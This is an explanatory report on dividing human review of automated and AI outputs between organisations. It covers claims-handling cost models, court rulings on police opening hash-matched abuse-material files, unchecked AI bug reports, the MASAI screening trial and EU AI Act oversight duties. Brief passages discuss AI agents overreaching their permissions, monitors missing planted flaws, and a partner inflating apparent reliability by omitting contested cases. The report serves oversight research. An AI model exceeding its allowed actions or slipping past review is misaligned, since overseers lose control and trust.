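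Chasing the missing bills takes the insurer 250 hours a month. If the handler could attach each bill in a minute, the work would take only 17 hours. More staff would also help, but only if they brought the insurer's capacity above 10,000 a month. At 9,000 the queue would keep growing, and at 11,000 the staff would need six months to clear it.

The staff may respond by reading faster. Of the 8,000 proposals they now read carefully each month, 160 are wrong, and they miss 32 of those. To read all 10,000 and still chase the bills, they would have to cut their reading time from six minutes per proposal to four and a half. If they still caught 80% of the errors, they would miss 40 and the queue would stop growing. If their catch rate fell to 50%, they would miss 100, and the extra 60 errors would cost the insurer 60,000 euros a month.

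The insurer could instead read 8,000 proposals carefully and release the other 2,000 unread, which would let 72 errors through. Reading all 10,000 faster is better only if reviewers still catch more than 64% of the errors. A manager who watches only the length of the queue cannot tell which option lets fewer errors through, because the queue stops growing either way.

### From an upload to a detective

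American police receive many reports of suspected child sexual abuse material through the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse. A platform's software flags a file, the platform reports it to NCMEC, and NCMEC makes the report, called a CyberTip, available to the police. In *United States v. Johnson*, Judge Pan (2026) describes a case in which nobody looked at the files until they reached a detective.

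Google's software relies on earlier human reviews. A trained employee or contractor views an image or video and classifies it as abuse material. Google then computes its hash, a string of characters that serves as a digital fingerprint, and stores the hash in a database. When users upload files, the software compares the files' hashes with those in the database. US law does not require Google to search for abuse material, but Google must report any that it finds.

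In October 2020 the software flagged files in Stephen Johnson's Google Drive account and sent 19 reports to NCMEC. NCMEC's computers made some automatic enquiries and forwarded the reports to a task force in Virginia, which referred the case to the police in Washington. Detective Thomas Sullivan read the reports in December. They listed about 220 files and noted that no Google employee had viewed them.

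Sullivan opened three or four of the videos, confirmed that they showed abuse, and drafted an application to search the whole account. A prosecutor then questioned whether the police needed a warrant even to open the files Google had sent. Sullivan therefore wrote a second application, for permission to view files the police already had. A magistrate judge refused to sign it because he thought no warrant was necessary. Sullivan then viewed all the files and obtained warrants for the account and for Johnson's home. A jury convicted Johnson, and the appeals court upheld the conviction in July 2026 without deciding whether Sullivan had needed a warrant to open the first videos.

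### Why an unviewed file may need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before they search something a person can reasonably expect to keep private. It does not restrict private companies. Under the private-search doctrine, the police may repeat a search that a private party has already made, as long as they go no further. In the leading case, *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees had opened a package, and government agents could then look inside without a warrant because they were virtually certain to find nothing else of significance.

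NCMEC cannot always view the files for the police. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that NCMEC is a governmental entity or agent, so the Fourth Amendment applies to it. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (2024), based on interviews with 66 people in industry, law enforcement and civil society, explains that NCMEC cannot open a file unless the platform has indicated that its staff viewed it. NCMEC also may not tell platforms what to look for, because a platform that searched on its instructions could become a government agent, and courts might then exclude the evidence. NCMEC therefore has to be careful even about putting best practices in writing, whereas an insurer can ask a handler to review more.

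In *United States v. Wilson*, Judge Berzon (2021) considered whether an automated match counts as a private search. Google had reported four of Luke Wilson's email attachments because they matched images that its employees had classified earlier. A San Diego officer then opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this was unconstitutional because nobody at Google had opened the attachments and the officer learned what the images showed, whereas Google's report had given only a general category. Even if employees had once viewed identical images in other people's files, that did not reduce Wilson's right to privacy in his own. The court vacated his conviction. The San Diego task force now gets a warrant before it opens a file that the platform has not viewed.

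Two other appeals courts have since agreed. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit also held that a match did not remove the user's rights in a file nobody had viewed, though it added that the match may well give the police sufficient grounds for a warrant. The Fourth Circuit agreed in March 2026, in Judge Thacker's ruling in *United States v. Lowers*. Carolina Journal's *Court touts digital privacy rights, yet upholds NC child porn ruling* reports that the court still let the conviction stand, partly because the detective had not tried to evade the warrant requirement.

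### Courts that accept a match

Other courts let the police rely on the match. As Pan explains, the Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Miller* (2020) held that the police need no warrant if the user's file exactly matches one that a private party has already reviewed. The Eleventh Circuit joined them in July 2026. In *United States v. Brillhart*, Judge Newsom (2026) reasoned that two files with the same hash are the same file, so an officer who opens the second one learns nothing materially new.

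Courts have even disagreed about searching the same images. The digital rights group EFF points out that California prosecuted Wilson separately, and a state appeals court allowed the search of the attachments months before the Ninth Circuit ruled against it.

Newsom considers it enough that a person once checked an identical file, while Berzon requires someone to have opened this user's copy. Newsom has the better argument on accuracy, because a moderator who opened an exact copy would see the same picture again. Berzon's ruling protects the user's privacy, so a second look at the picture by a Google employee matters even if it catches no errors.

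The argument from accuracy is weaker for inexact matches. The software in Johnson's case flags a video if any part of it matches known material or a slightly modified version of it. Pan knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match and did not want to be the first to accept one.

Snapchat's software flagged a 16-second video in Michael Gasper's account, and nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC had viewed it. According to *Brief in Opposition* (Kaul, Conway and Blimling, 2026), Wisconsin's filing in Gasper's case, the software compares pieces of files so that it can also recognise altered copies. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held in January 2026 that the police could view the video without a warrant, because the match made them virtually certain of what it showed. It added that this would be so even if the software were unreliable, according to Courthouse News. A legal right to open a file therefore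 does not guarantee that the report is correct.

Gasper asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. Kaul and colleagues concede that the courts are in conflict but argue that this is the wrong case to resolve it, since Gasper has not yet been convicted. The docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) lists the request for the justices' conference on 28 September 2026. In federal cases, the appeals courts' rulings require an extra step for an unviewed file in New York or Virginia, but not in Texas or Florida if the file is an exact match.

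### Reports that police cannot use

NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024, 13.8 million of them from Meta. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 21.3 million for 2025, with 61.8 million files attached. Meta sent nearly 11 million of these reports, about half. Most reports concerned users in other countries, but more than 2 million, about 5,500 a day, related to the United States.

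Investigators testified in 2026 that many of the reports they received were unusable. NCMEC made detailed complaints in a letter of 16 March to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises them:

- Only 4% of the reports from Grindr, a dating app, contained any location information.
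- TikTok routinely reported content that had nothing to do with child exploitation.
- Nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports had problems of consistency and quality, and the police could not pursue many of them.
- Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million reports, and none of them gave the police a location or a suspect.

Amazon's reports came from scans of material for training AI models. People at Amazon reviewed the reports after Amazon had sent them, and found that 99.6% were false positives and 4,376 contained confirmed abuse material, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

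These complaints differ from the warrant problem. Google's reports on Johnson were accurate and identified the account, but nobody at Google had viewed the files. If a moderator had viewed them and recorded doing so, the prosecutor would have had no reason to hesitate. Viewing the files in a Grindr report would not have supplied the missing location. Human review would have helped with Amazon's reports, because there the software was usually wrong.

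NCMEC labels some reports "informational" to try to limit the work that poor reports cause. These reports either contain too little information to act on or concern widely shared images that people pass on as a joke or out of outrage. According to NCMEC's *Briefly*, some police agencies no longer accept informational reports. The share of such reports fell from about 50% in 2023 to 22% in 2024, mainly because Meta started to bundle reports of the same viral content rather than because platforms wrote better reports. NCMEC estimates that the share would have been 46% without bundling.

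### Meta's answer

In a letter to Grassley on 19 May, Meta (2026) objected that NCMEC had left out much of the company's work, including more than 100 technical improvements since May 2024. Meta accepted some of the criticism. It had sent many duplicate reports in mid-2025 after it extended its scanning on Instagram, and a fault in how it grouped files had put unrelated violent content into some reports. It said it had fixed both problems.

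Another complaint concerned software that estimates whether a user who claims to be an adult is really a child. The police had told Meta that its reports did not give the reasons for these estimates. Even if an estimate was right, the police could not get a judge's approval to request the user's records without those reasons. Meta now explains the technology in its reports, includes at least 30 messages from any reported conversation, and marks cases in which the user never admits to being younger.

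Meta also said that NCMEC had caused part of the overload. In January 2026 Meta discovered a coding error at NCMEC that sent lower-priority reports directly to police task forces. According to Meta, correcting the error meant the task forces received about 45% fewer reports without abuse material. If so, better review at Meta would not have prevented that part of the problem. Meta did not say how many of the reported files its staff had viewed.

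### Why platforms do not view every file

Platforms have good reasons for sending some reports without human review. The Stanford researchers mention limited staff and the wish to protect moderators from harmful images. NCMEC adds that automated reports cost platforms less than reports that a moderator or lawyer has reviewed.

The 2025 reports also contained 61.8 million files. Spending 30 seconds on each would take 515,000 hours, or about a year's work for 300 people. Much of that time would go on material that people had already seen, because only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in reports to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. NCMEC uses hash matching to spare its staff from viewing the same material again.

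Speed is another reason, because software can send a report within moments, while a file that needs a moderator has to wait. In 2025 NCMEC passed on more than 53,000 reports that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. A platform that held every report until somebody had viewed it might delay some of these. Unless the platform hired enough moderators, holding reports would also move the queue from the police to the platform without shortening it.

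Another viewing may not make a report of known material more accurate. NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share with companies. A tired moderator who glances at an exact copy is unlikely to improve on that, although the police might not have to apply for a warrant if the moderator has looked at it.

### Proposed remedies

The easiest remedy is for platforms to record when a moderator has already viewed a file. The reporting form has a box labelled "File Viewed by Company", but the Stanford researchers found that platforms often do not indicate whether anyone has viewed the file. If a moderator has viewed it and the platform leaves the box empty, the police may still need a warrant.

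Platforms could also view one or two files in each report instead of all of them. The police should then be able to open those files without a warrant, even in New York, and use them to apply for a warrant for the rest. Sullivan needed only three or four of Johnson's 220 files to draft his first application. Viewing one file in each report would take about a third as long as viewing them all.

Moderators can catch the most errors by concentrating on files that the software has flagged without an exact match. According to Newsom, Google already has an employee look at a suspicious file if its hash is not in the database. Amazon now has people confirm what its software detects on the public web before sending a report.

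The police could instead apply for a warrant whenever a file is unviewed, as they do in San Diego. They would probably get it, since the magistrate judge in Johnson's case found sufficient grounds, although he refused to sign. This protects users' privacy and spares moderators from viewing the file, but it leaves the work and the delay with the police and judges. The Stanford researchers warned that platforms often deleted the preserved material before the police followed up, because they had to keep it for only 90 days. Congress extended the period to a year in the REPORT Act of 2024, which makes the delay less damaging to an investigation but doesn't shorten it for the child.

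The researchers also wanted the Supreme Court to settle the conflict between the appeals courts. If the Court accepted hash matches in place of human viewing, platforms would no longer have to view exact copies for the police. If it required human viewing, the police would at least know they needed a warrant to open files the platform had not viewed. Under either ruling, the police would still receive some reports without a location.

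NCMEC wants laws that encourage platforms to include details about the user and the child in their reports. Current law requires platforms to report what they find but not to give any specific information. Some platforms object to the cost. Some privacy advocates argue that companies should hand over more details only case by case, when the police request them or have a court order. Their objection is strongest where the software is often wrong, because if a platform attached names to reports as unreliable as Amazon's, the police would receive the details of many innocent people. A duty to include more information would therefore be safer if platforms also had to check uncertain detections first.

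Public criticism has already had some effect. In August 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies in the inquiry had taken substantive measures, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Grindr, for example, had resent about 7,000 old reports with location information and promised to do the same for another 54,000. NCMEC had pointed out Grindr's failings before and got little response, so a senator's involvement may have mattered more than the feedback.

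### Unchecked reports to open-source projects

Maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can use and help improve, face a similar burden without the constitutional complications. Someone can ask an AI model to find a security flaw in a program and send the maintainers its answer without testing it.

In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data transfer tool curl, wrote that only about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year described a real vulnerability. Three or four members of the security team usually spent half an hour or more each on a report. At that rate, the team spent at least 30 hours for every real vulnerability. Stenberg classed about a fifth of the reports as AI "slop", so AI was not the only source of bad ones. Until the end of January 2026, curl paid rewards for real vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to send in anything that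 might qualify.

AI can also help maintainers if the sender uses it with care. In autumn 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible faults found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. Proposed code changes can burden maintainers in the same way as security reports. A contributor can generate a change in minutes, but a maintainer has to understand it before accepting it and may have to look after it for years.

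Maintainers have more freedom than the police to turn work away. They can insist on a test that reproduces the fault, or ban people who repeatedly send worthless reports. However, requiring a test will also exclude some real faults found by people who do not know how to write one. As AI models improve, a larger share of reports may be correct, but maintainers will still need time to confirm and repair each fault.

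## Rules for reconciling different levels of review

Organisations that run a system together need a rule for when they want different amounts of review. They could apply the strictest partner's level to everyone, name one partner to review for all, accept each other's reviews, or set the level according to the risk of each output.

### The strictest partner's level applies to all

One rule is that every partner reviews at least as much as the most demanding partner wants. Nobody has to measure how many errors reviewers catch or trust another partner's staff, and no partner takes on more risk than it would accept alone. The rule works best for decisions that are few, serious and hard to reverse. For example, if one of two allies requires a person to approve every strike, both can apply that requirement to all the strikes they plan together.

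The partners must be able to tell which level is strictest. Suppose two employees of the handler approve each proposal from a summary, while one employee of the insurer reads the original documents. Neither level is stricter overall, because the handler uses more reviewers and the insurer gives its reviewer more information. Combining the strictest parts would require two people to read every file in full, which neither company asked for.

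The partners also need enough reviewers. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a design for software built around AI agents, warns that reviews can get worse when approval requests are too frequent or reviewers are short of time. If the claims handler and the insurer both skimmed every proposal and each caught only half of the errors, they would spend 100,000 euros a month on reviews and lose 55,000 on errors. One careful review of every proposal would cost 94,000 in total.

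The rule may be impossible to follow where AI agents do most of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. If a partner insisted on human review of all such activity, the amount of review would have to increase more than ten thousandfold from that level.

### One named partner reviews for all

The partners can instead agree that only one of them will do the reviewing. This avoids duplicate work and the law firms' mistake of each thinking the other had checked. It works best when one partner holds the complete file. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can be spread across organisations, but only if each task is explicitly allocated.

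*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that when AI agents work across organisations, the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, should keep oversight coherent along the whole chain. That operator is well placed to see what each agent did, but may still be unable to keep up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that each added agent brings more actions to review and that interactions between agents become harder to interpret.

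The named partner needs the authority to stop an output, evidence of the errors that would hurt the other partners, and a reason to read carefully. The handler has little reason of its own to read carefully. Reviewing everything would leave it 34,000 euros a month worse off, so it would want at least that much from the insurer. The insurer would pay up to 50,000 euros a month, which is what doing the reviews itself would cost, so the two could agree on a payment between those amounts.

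However, a fixed payment would not keep the handler careful. If the handler saved 25,000 euros by halving its reading time, and its catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, another 80 errors would get through each month. Those errors would cost the handler 8,000 euros and the insurer 80,000, so the handler would still gain 17,000 euros.

### Partners recognise each other's reviews

Under mutual recognition, each partner keeps its own reviewers but accepts the other's review instead of repeating it. The rule suits partners that already do similar work. For example, two insurers that often share the cost of a claim could each review half of the shared claims rather than both reviewing all of them. Each insurer must know that the other's reviewers catch the errors it cares about in the outputs of the system they share.

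Reviewers who do well on one AI system may do less well on another. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested how well 801 untrained volunteers caught mistakes made by four commercial face recognition algorithms. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of photographs from one algorithm. Nine pairs showed different people whom the algorithm had wrongly matched, and three showed the same person. The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but volunteers caught more of some algorithms' mistakes than others'.

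The volunteers also caught fewer mistakes when the algorithm's security setting was stricter. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches, but the remaining ones involve people the algorithm scores as very similar. A border agency that recognised another agency's reviews could therefore be misled if the two used different algorithms, or the same algorithm at different settings. The researchers chose the hardest pairs at each setting and did not show volunteers the algorithm's result, so the experiment compares conditions but does not measure what share of mistakes trained border staff would catch.

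### The level depends on the risk of the output

In risk-based review, the partners check risky outputs more thoroughly and give the rest little or no review. This works best when a small share of outputs accounts for most of the errors or possible harm. The partners must be able to identify that share before review.

A confidence score from the AI may not do this reliably. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight configurations that differed in such things as the prompt and the answer format. Accuracy varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%. But a rule that sent every output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a human would have flagged 0.9% of outputs in one configuration and 41.0% in another.

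If two partners used those configurations on 10,000 claims, one would review 90 and the other 4,100 under the same written rule. Part of the difference comes from how Yorke extracted the scores. In some configurations the model wrote out its reasoning first, so the score could come from a point before its final answer. Yorke did not treat the scores as probabilities of being right, and partners should not either unless they have tested them.

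### Comparing the costs

The figures come from the claims example, with each error that gets through costing 1,100 euros. Suppose the companies can identify a risky fifth of the proposals, 2,000 a month, that contains 160 of the 200 errors. Reviewing that fifth twice, independently, costs 2 × 2,000 × 5 = 20,000 euros. On average, 160 × 0.2² = 6.4 errors get past both reviews, and the 40 errors among the other proposals also get through. The total is 20,000 + 46.4 × 1,100 = 71,040 euros. The other totals are calculated in the same way.

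| Arrangement | Cost of reviews (euros) | Errors that get through | Total monthly cost (euros) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No review | 0 | 200 | 220,000 |
| One review of everything | 50,000 | 40 | 94,000 |
| Two independent reviews of everything | 100,000 | 8 | 108,800 |
| One review of the risky fifth | 10,000 | 72 | 89,200 |
| Two independent reviews of the risky fifth | 20,000 | 46.4 | 71,040 |
| Two reviews of the risky fifth, each catching half | 20,000 | 80 | 108,000 |
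| Two independent reviews of the risky fifth, one of the rest | 60,000 | 14.4 | 75,840 |

If the strictest partner wants both companies to review everything, the cost is 108,800 euros at best. Naming one reviewer or recognising each other's reviews lowers it to 94,000 euros if the remaining review is careful. Risk-based review is cheapest here, but only if the companies sort the proposals well enough that the fifth they review twice contains at least 139 of the 200 errors. A fifth picked at random would contain about 40 errors, and the total cost would be 197,760 euros.

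Two reviewers are cheaper than a single careful one only if each still catches more than about 62% of the errors in the risky fifth. If sharing the work cut each reviewer's catch rate to 60%, in line with the loss of effort in Cymek's experiments, two reviews would cost 92,160 euros, compared with 89,200 for one. The second review would also be less useful if the reviewers tended to miss the same errors.

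More expensive errors justify more review. If an error cost the companies more than 1,250 euros, reviewing the remaining 8,000 proposals once would save them money. Above 6,250 euros, reviewing every proposal twice would be cheapest.

Sorting by risk can also remove the disagreement between the companies. In the risky fifth, 8% of proposals are wrong, above the 6.25% at which review starts to save the handler money. Among the rest, only 0.5% are wrong, below the insurer's threshold of 0.625%. Under its own cost rule, each company therefore wants only the risky proposals reviewed. They may still argue about who does the work, since each would save money if the other did it.

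The comparison leaves out delay, the cost of sorting the proposals, the claimant's losses and the reviews that people are owed whatever the error rate. It also leaves out the cost of false alarms. A reviewer who checked every proposal and wrongly rejected 5% of the correct ones would stop 490 correct proposals a month, about three times the number of errors they caught.

### The Swedish mammography trial

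The Swedish MASAI trial tested risk-based review in breast-cancer screening. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each woman's images, or to screening supported by AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes an AI group in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on riskier images the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists made the final decision on whether to call a woman back. The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, so the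 two readings were not independent.

The score picked out risky images well. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 7.2% of examinations scored 10, and these contained 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI group needed 61,248 readings in the whole trial, 44% fewer than the other group's 109,692. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it. False alarms were about equally common, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the other.

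The main measure was the number of cancers doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI group could have at most 20% more of these than the standard group. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. Allowing for chance, the true rate in the AI group could be from 35% lower to 18% higher, which is within the limit. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers and standard screening 73.8%, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

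These results are good evidence that an AI score can direct human review to where it is most useful. They do not show how much of the benefit came from the score, because the marks on the images may also have helped radiologists find cancers. They also do not support leaving low-risk outputs unread, since at least one radiologist read every examination. The claims companies would follow MASAI more closely if they reviewed the risky fifth twice and everything else once, which would cost 75,840 euros.

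MASAI tested risk-based review, not agreement between organisations. The radiologists all worked at one unit in Malmö, within one screening programme and with one AI product, so no organisation had to accept another's risk scores or rely on another's staff.

### How the EU and the US assessed each other's inspectors

Outside AI, the European Union and the United States have had to decide when to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. They sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year, even if it had a good record. In 1998 they agreed to recognise each other's inspections. The text, *U.S. - EC MRA Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices Annex*, required "a demonstrated pattern of consistent performance", but the two sides never fully put it into practice.

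The US and the EU tried again with more preparation. From 2014, staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) watched European countries audit one another's inspectorates. They first watched British and Norwegian auditors in Sweden, and had seen 13 more audits by the time of the new agreement, according to RAPS (2017), a society for regulatory professionals. The audits used 78 indicators, and auditors visited factories to watch inspectors at work, according to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement I Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023).

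Under the EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), each European authority had to send the FDA a package that included the audit report, a questionnaire on conflicts of interest, four inspection reports, the training files of the inspectors responsible for those reports, and a list of the factories it supervised. The EU assessed the FDA by auditing it and comparing the two sides' legal requirements. The two systems only had to be similar enough for one side's inspection to give the other the information it needed, so neither side had to copy the other's procedures.

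The FDA assessed each country separately because national authorities have some freedom in how they apply EU law. It recognised a first group of countries in November 2017 and the last, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). Some recognition was partial. The FDA's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRA)* shows that it did not accept Malta's inspections for sterile medicines, and accepted Slovakia's only for certain active ingredients.

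Under the agreement, accepting a report means relying on its facts. Each side still decides what to do about them and may inspect a factory itself, although this should be exceptional. Similarly, the insurer could accept the claims handler's finding that a repair bill is genuine and still decide for itself whether the policy covers the damage.

### An equivalent assessment of AI reviewers

The insurer could assess the handler's reviewers in much the same way. Its staff would watch them work, read a sample of their decisions alongside the original files, and check their training, workload and conflicts of interest. The insurer could then recognise their reviews for only some claims, such as repair bills but not injuries.

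The inspection agreement does not require either side to measure how many faults its inspectors miss. Partners in an AI system can measure this by planting false claims among real ones, which is much easier than planting faults in a factory. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends scoring such tests for false alarms as well as misses. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

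The same work shows why partners should test reviewers both with and without their software. In its illustration, an organisation detects 91.1% of errors with an automated checker but only 50.0% when the checker is unavailable. A partner that saw only the higher figure would overestimate how well the reviewers detect errors on their own. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes planting flaws to measure how many get past both AI monitors and human reviewers, and notes that nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers at AI companies.

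*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests further measurements that partners could exchange:

- the usual review time compared with the time available, and the length of the queue
- the share of decision records with missing information
- how often reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation
- how often reviewers overrule the AI compared with how often it is wrong.

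The partners also have to decide how large a difference they will tolerate, as the MASAI researchers did. A test with 100 planted errors for each company could not reliably distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 70%, but about 400 each would usually be enough. If the insurer's own staff catch 80% of errors and it would accept at most 20% more missed errors from the handler's reviewers, those reviewers would need a catch rate of at least 76%. Showing that two equally good teams differ by no more than that margin would take well over a thousand planted errors for each. Most partners will have to accept a wider margin or build up results over several months.

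### Who classifies the risk

The handler knows how its AI works, and the insurer knows what a wrong payment costs. But if the handler pays for the reviews, it saves money by classifying claims as low-risk, while the insurer has little reason to limit how many claims it classifies as high-risk.

The handler can estimate how likely an error is, and each company can state what an error would cost it. Both figures matter because a claim with only a 0.5% chance of error is still worth reviewing if the error would cost 100,000 euros, since a 5-euro review would save 400 euros on average. Refusals may need a separate class because the claimant bears the loss from a wrong one. When the software cannot score a claim, the companies can follow MASAI, where images that the software failed to process got the standard double reading.

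Rules written in advance can miss risks that people would notice in a particular case. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who set approval rules for an AI agent beforehand with people who approved its actions one by one. Overreach meant actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. In the initial sample of 94 participants, those who relied on their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach. Only 16 people set rules, so the true difference could be from 10 to 40 points. The participants were individuals in a simulation, but the result is a reason to let any reviewer move a claim into a higher class.

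The companies should also keep checking the low-risk class. A careful audit of 400 low-risk proposals a month would find about two errors if the error rate is still 0.5%, and about eight if it has risen to 2%. Comparing two AI systems' scores is a weaker check. In Yorke's experiment, all eight configurations chose the same topic for 191 questions where human coders had chosen a different one.

### Settling disagreements

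Two reviewers may disagree about the same output. In MASAI, radiologists could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two of them reviewed it again and decided together. This happened in 3.8% of the AI group's examinations. The claims companies could do the same before payment. For decisions that cannot wait, they would have to agree beforehand on whose view prevails.

Disagreements about the level of review are harder to settle, because the partners may want different things even when they agree on the facts. In the inspection agreement's joint committee, the EU and the US have one vote each and decisions must be unanimous, so the committee could become deadlocked. But a side that distrusts a report can refuse it for stated reasons, ask the inspectors to explain, request a new inspection, or carry out its own.

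The claims companies could likewise keep the stricter level while they gather evidence. If the insurer in the example insisted on one review of each of the 8,000 low-risk proposals, the reviews would cost 40,000 euros a month and prevent errors worth 35,200 euros, so the two companies' combined loss would be only 4,800 euros a month. A time limit would stop the more cautious partner from using a request for more evidence to keep the stricter level indefinitely.

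### When partners may lower a level

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would let organisations relax approval requirements once an agent has shown that it is reliable. The partners therefore need to agree how much evidence is enough. One review costs the two claims companies more than it saves when fewer than about 0.57% of proposals are wrong. If a careful audit of 530 randomly chosen proposals finds no errors, the true rate is probably below that. However, an audit of this size would usually find at least one error in a class of proposals with an error rate of 0.5%, so partners whose error rate is close to the threshold would need a much larger audit to justify less review.

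The audit has to include the disputed cases. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the main configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers had changed. Similarly, a handler could make its AI look ready for less review by leaving contested claims out of its record.

A new version of the AI can make old evidence unreliable. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the software used in MASAI with a later version on Norwegian screening data. The later version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. But among cancers that screening had missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds, the share with the top score stayed at about 45%. The companies should repeat their tests after each major update, even if the supplier reports better accuracy.

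Organisations can lower a level of review more safely if they do it in stages and decide in advance what would reverse the change. The MASAI researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening was finding only three cancers per 1,000 women. The check showed that it was finding 6.1 per 1,000. The EU and the US also extended their agreement on inspections gradually, adding veterinary medicines in 2023. Since October 2025, after a pilot, European authorities may also rely on FDA inspections in other countries.

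It should also be easier to raise the level of review than to lower it. Under the inspection agreement, either side can suspend its recognition of an authority without the other's consent, but recognition resumes only if both agree or the authority passes a new assessment. The insurer could have a similar right to restore full review if errors increase. The companies would then need to keep enough trained reviewers and give them regular practice without the AI.

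## How law and technical standards divide oversight between supplier and operator

The claims companies can choose any of these arrangements, but the law may already require some human oversight. The EU AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the supplier (the "provider" in the Act) and the operator (the "deployer"). This section assumes that the claims AI is high-risk under the Act, as many hiring and credit-scoring systems are.

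Neither company could avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

### What the supplier must provide

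Suppose a software company supplies the claims AI and the handler uses it. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the company to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The company can build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the operator to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

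The people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

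The software company might build in a button for rejecting a proposal and show the repair bill beside it, while leaving the handler to rotate tired reviewers.

A supplier can also shift work to the operator by specifying oversight measures instead of building them into the system. Writing an instruction to compare every proposal with the original file takes the software company almost no effort, but following it would take the handler 1,000 hours a month. Article 14 limits this only in general terms, by requiring that the specified measures be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer".

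Oversight under Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An overpayment mainly costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal might leave a family in an unsafe house. The Act therefore gives the companies little reason to review payments, but it could require them to review refusals more than they would choose to based on their own figures, which leave out the claimant's loss.

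### What the operator must do

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the operator must use the system according to the supplier's instructions and monitor it. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. If the operator has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier or distributor and the responsible authority.

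The operator remains free to organise its own staff and activities when carrying out the measures the supplier specifies. The software company could specify that a person must approve every refusal, while the handler decides which employees do so. It is less clear whether the software company could also require six minutes of reading time.

These instructions carry more weight than ordinary terms of use, because an EU operator that ignores an oversight measure in the instructions for a high-risk system would break the law as well as its contract. Anthropic had only its contract to rely on when it wanted a human to approve strikes. The Act would not have helped Anthropic, even in Europe, because it excludes military systems.

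Article 26 sets no catch rate, review time or share of outputs that a person must see. One handler might assign a single trained reviewer to 10,000 proposals and another might assign seven. Both could argue that they comply, though the first would have difficulty showing that its reviewer had enough support.

### When a partner becomes the supplier

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, another company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. In the first case, the companies can allocate the duties differently by contract.

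The handler could do the last of these without writing any software. If it set up a general-purpose chatbot to assess claims, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and have to meet Article 14 itself. Data Protection Report gives the similar example of an employer that creates an agent to sift CVs.

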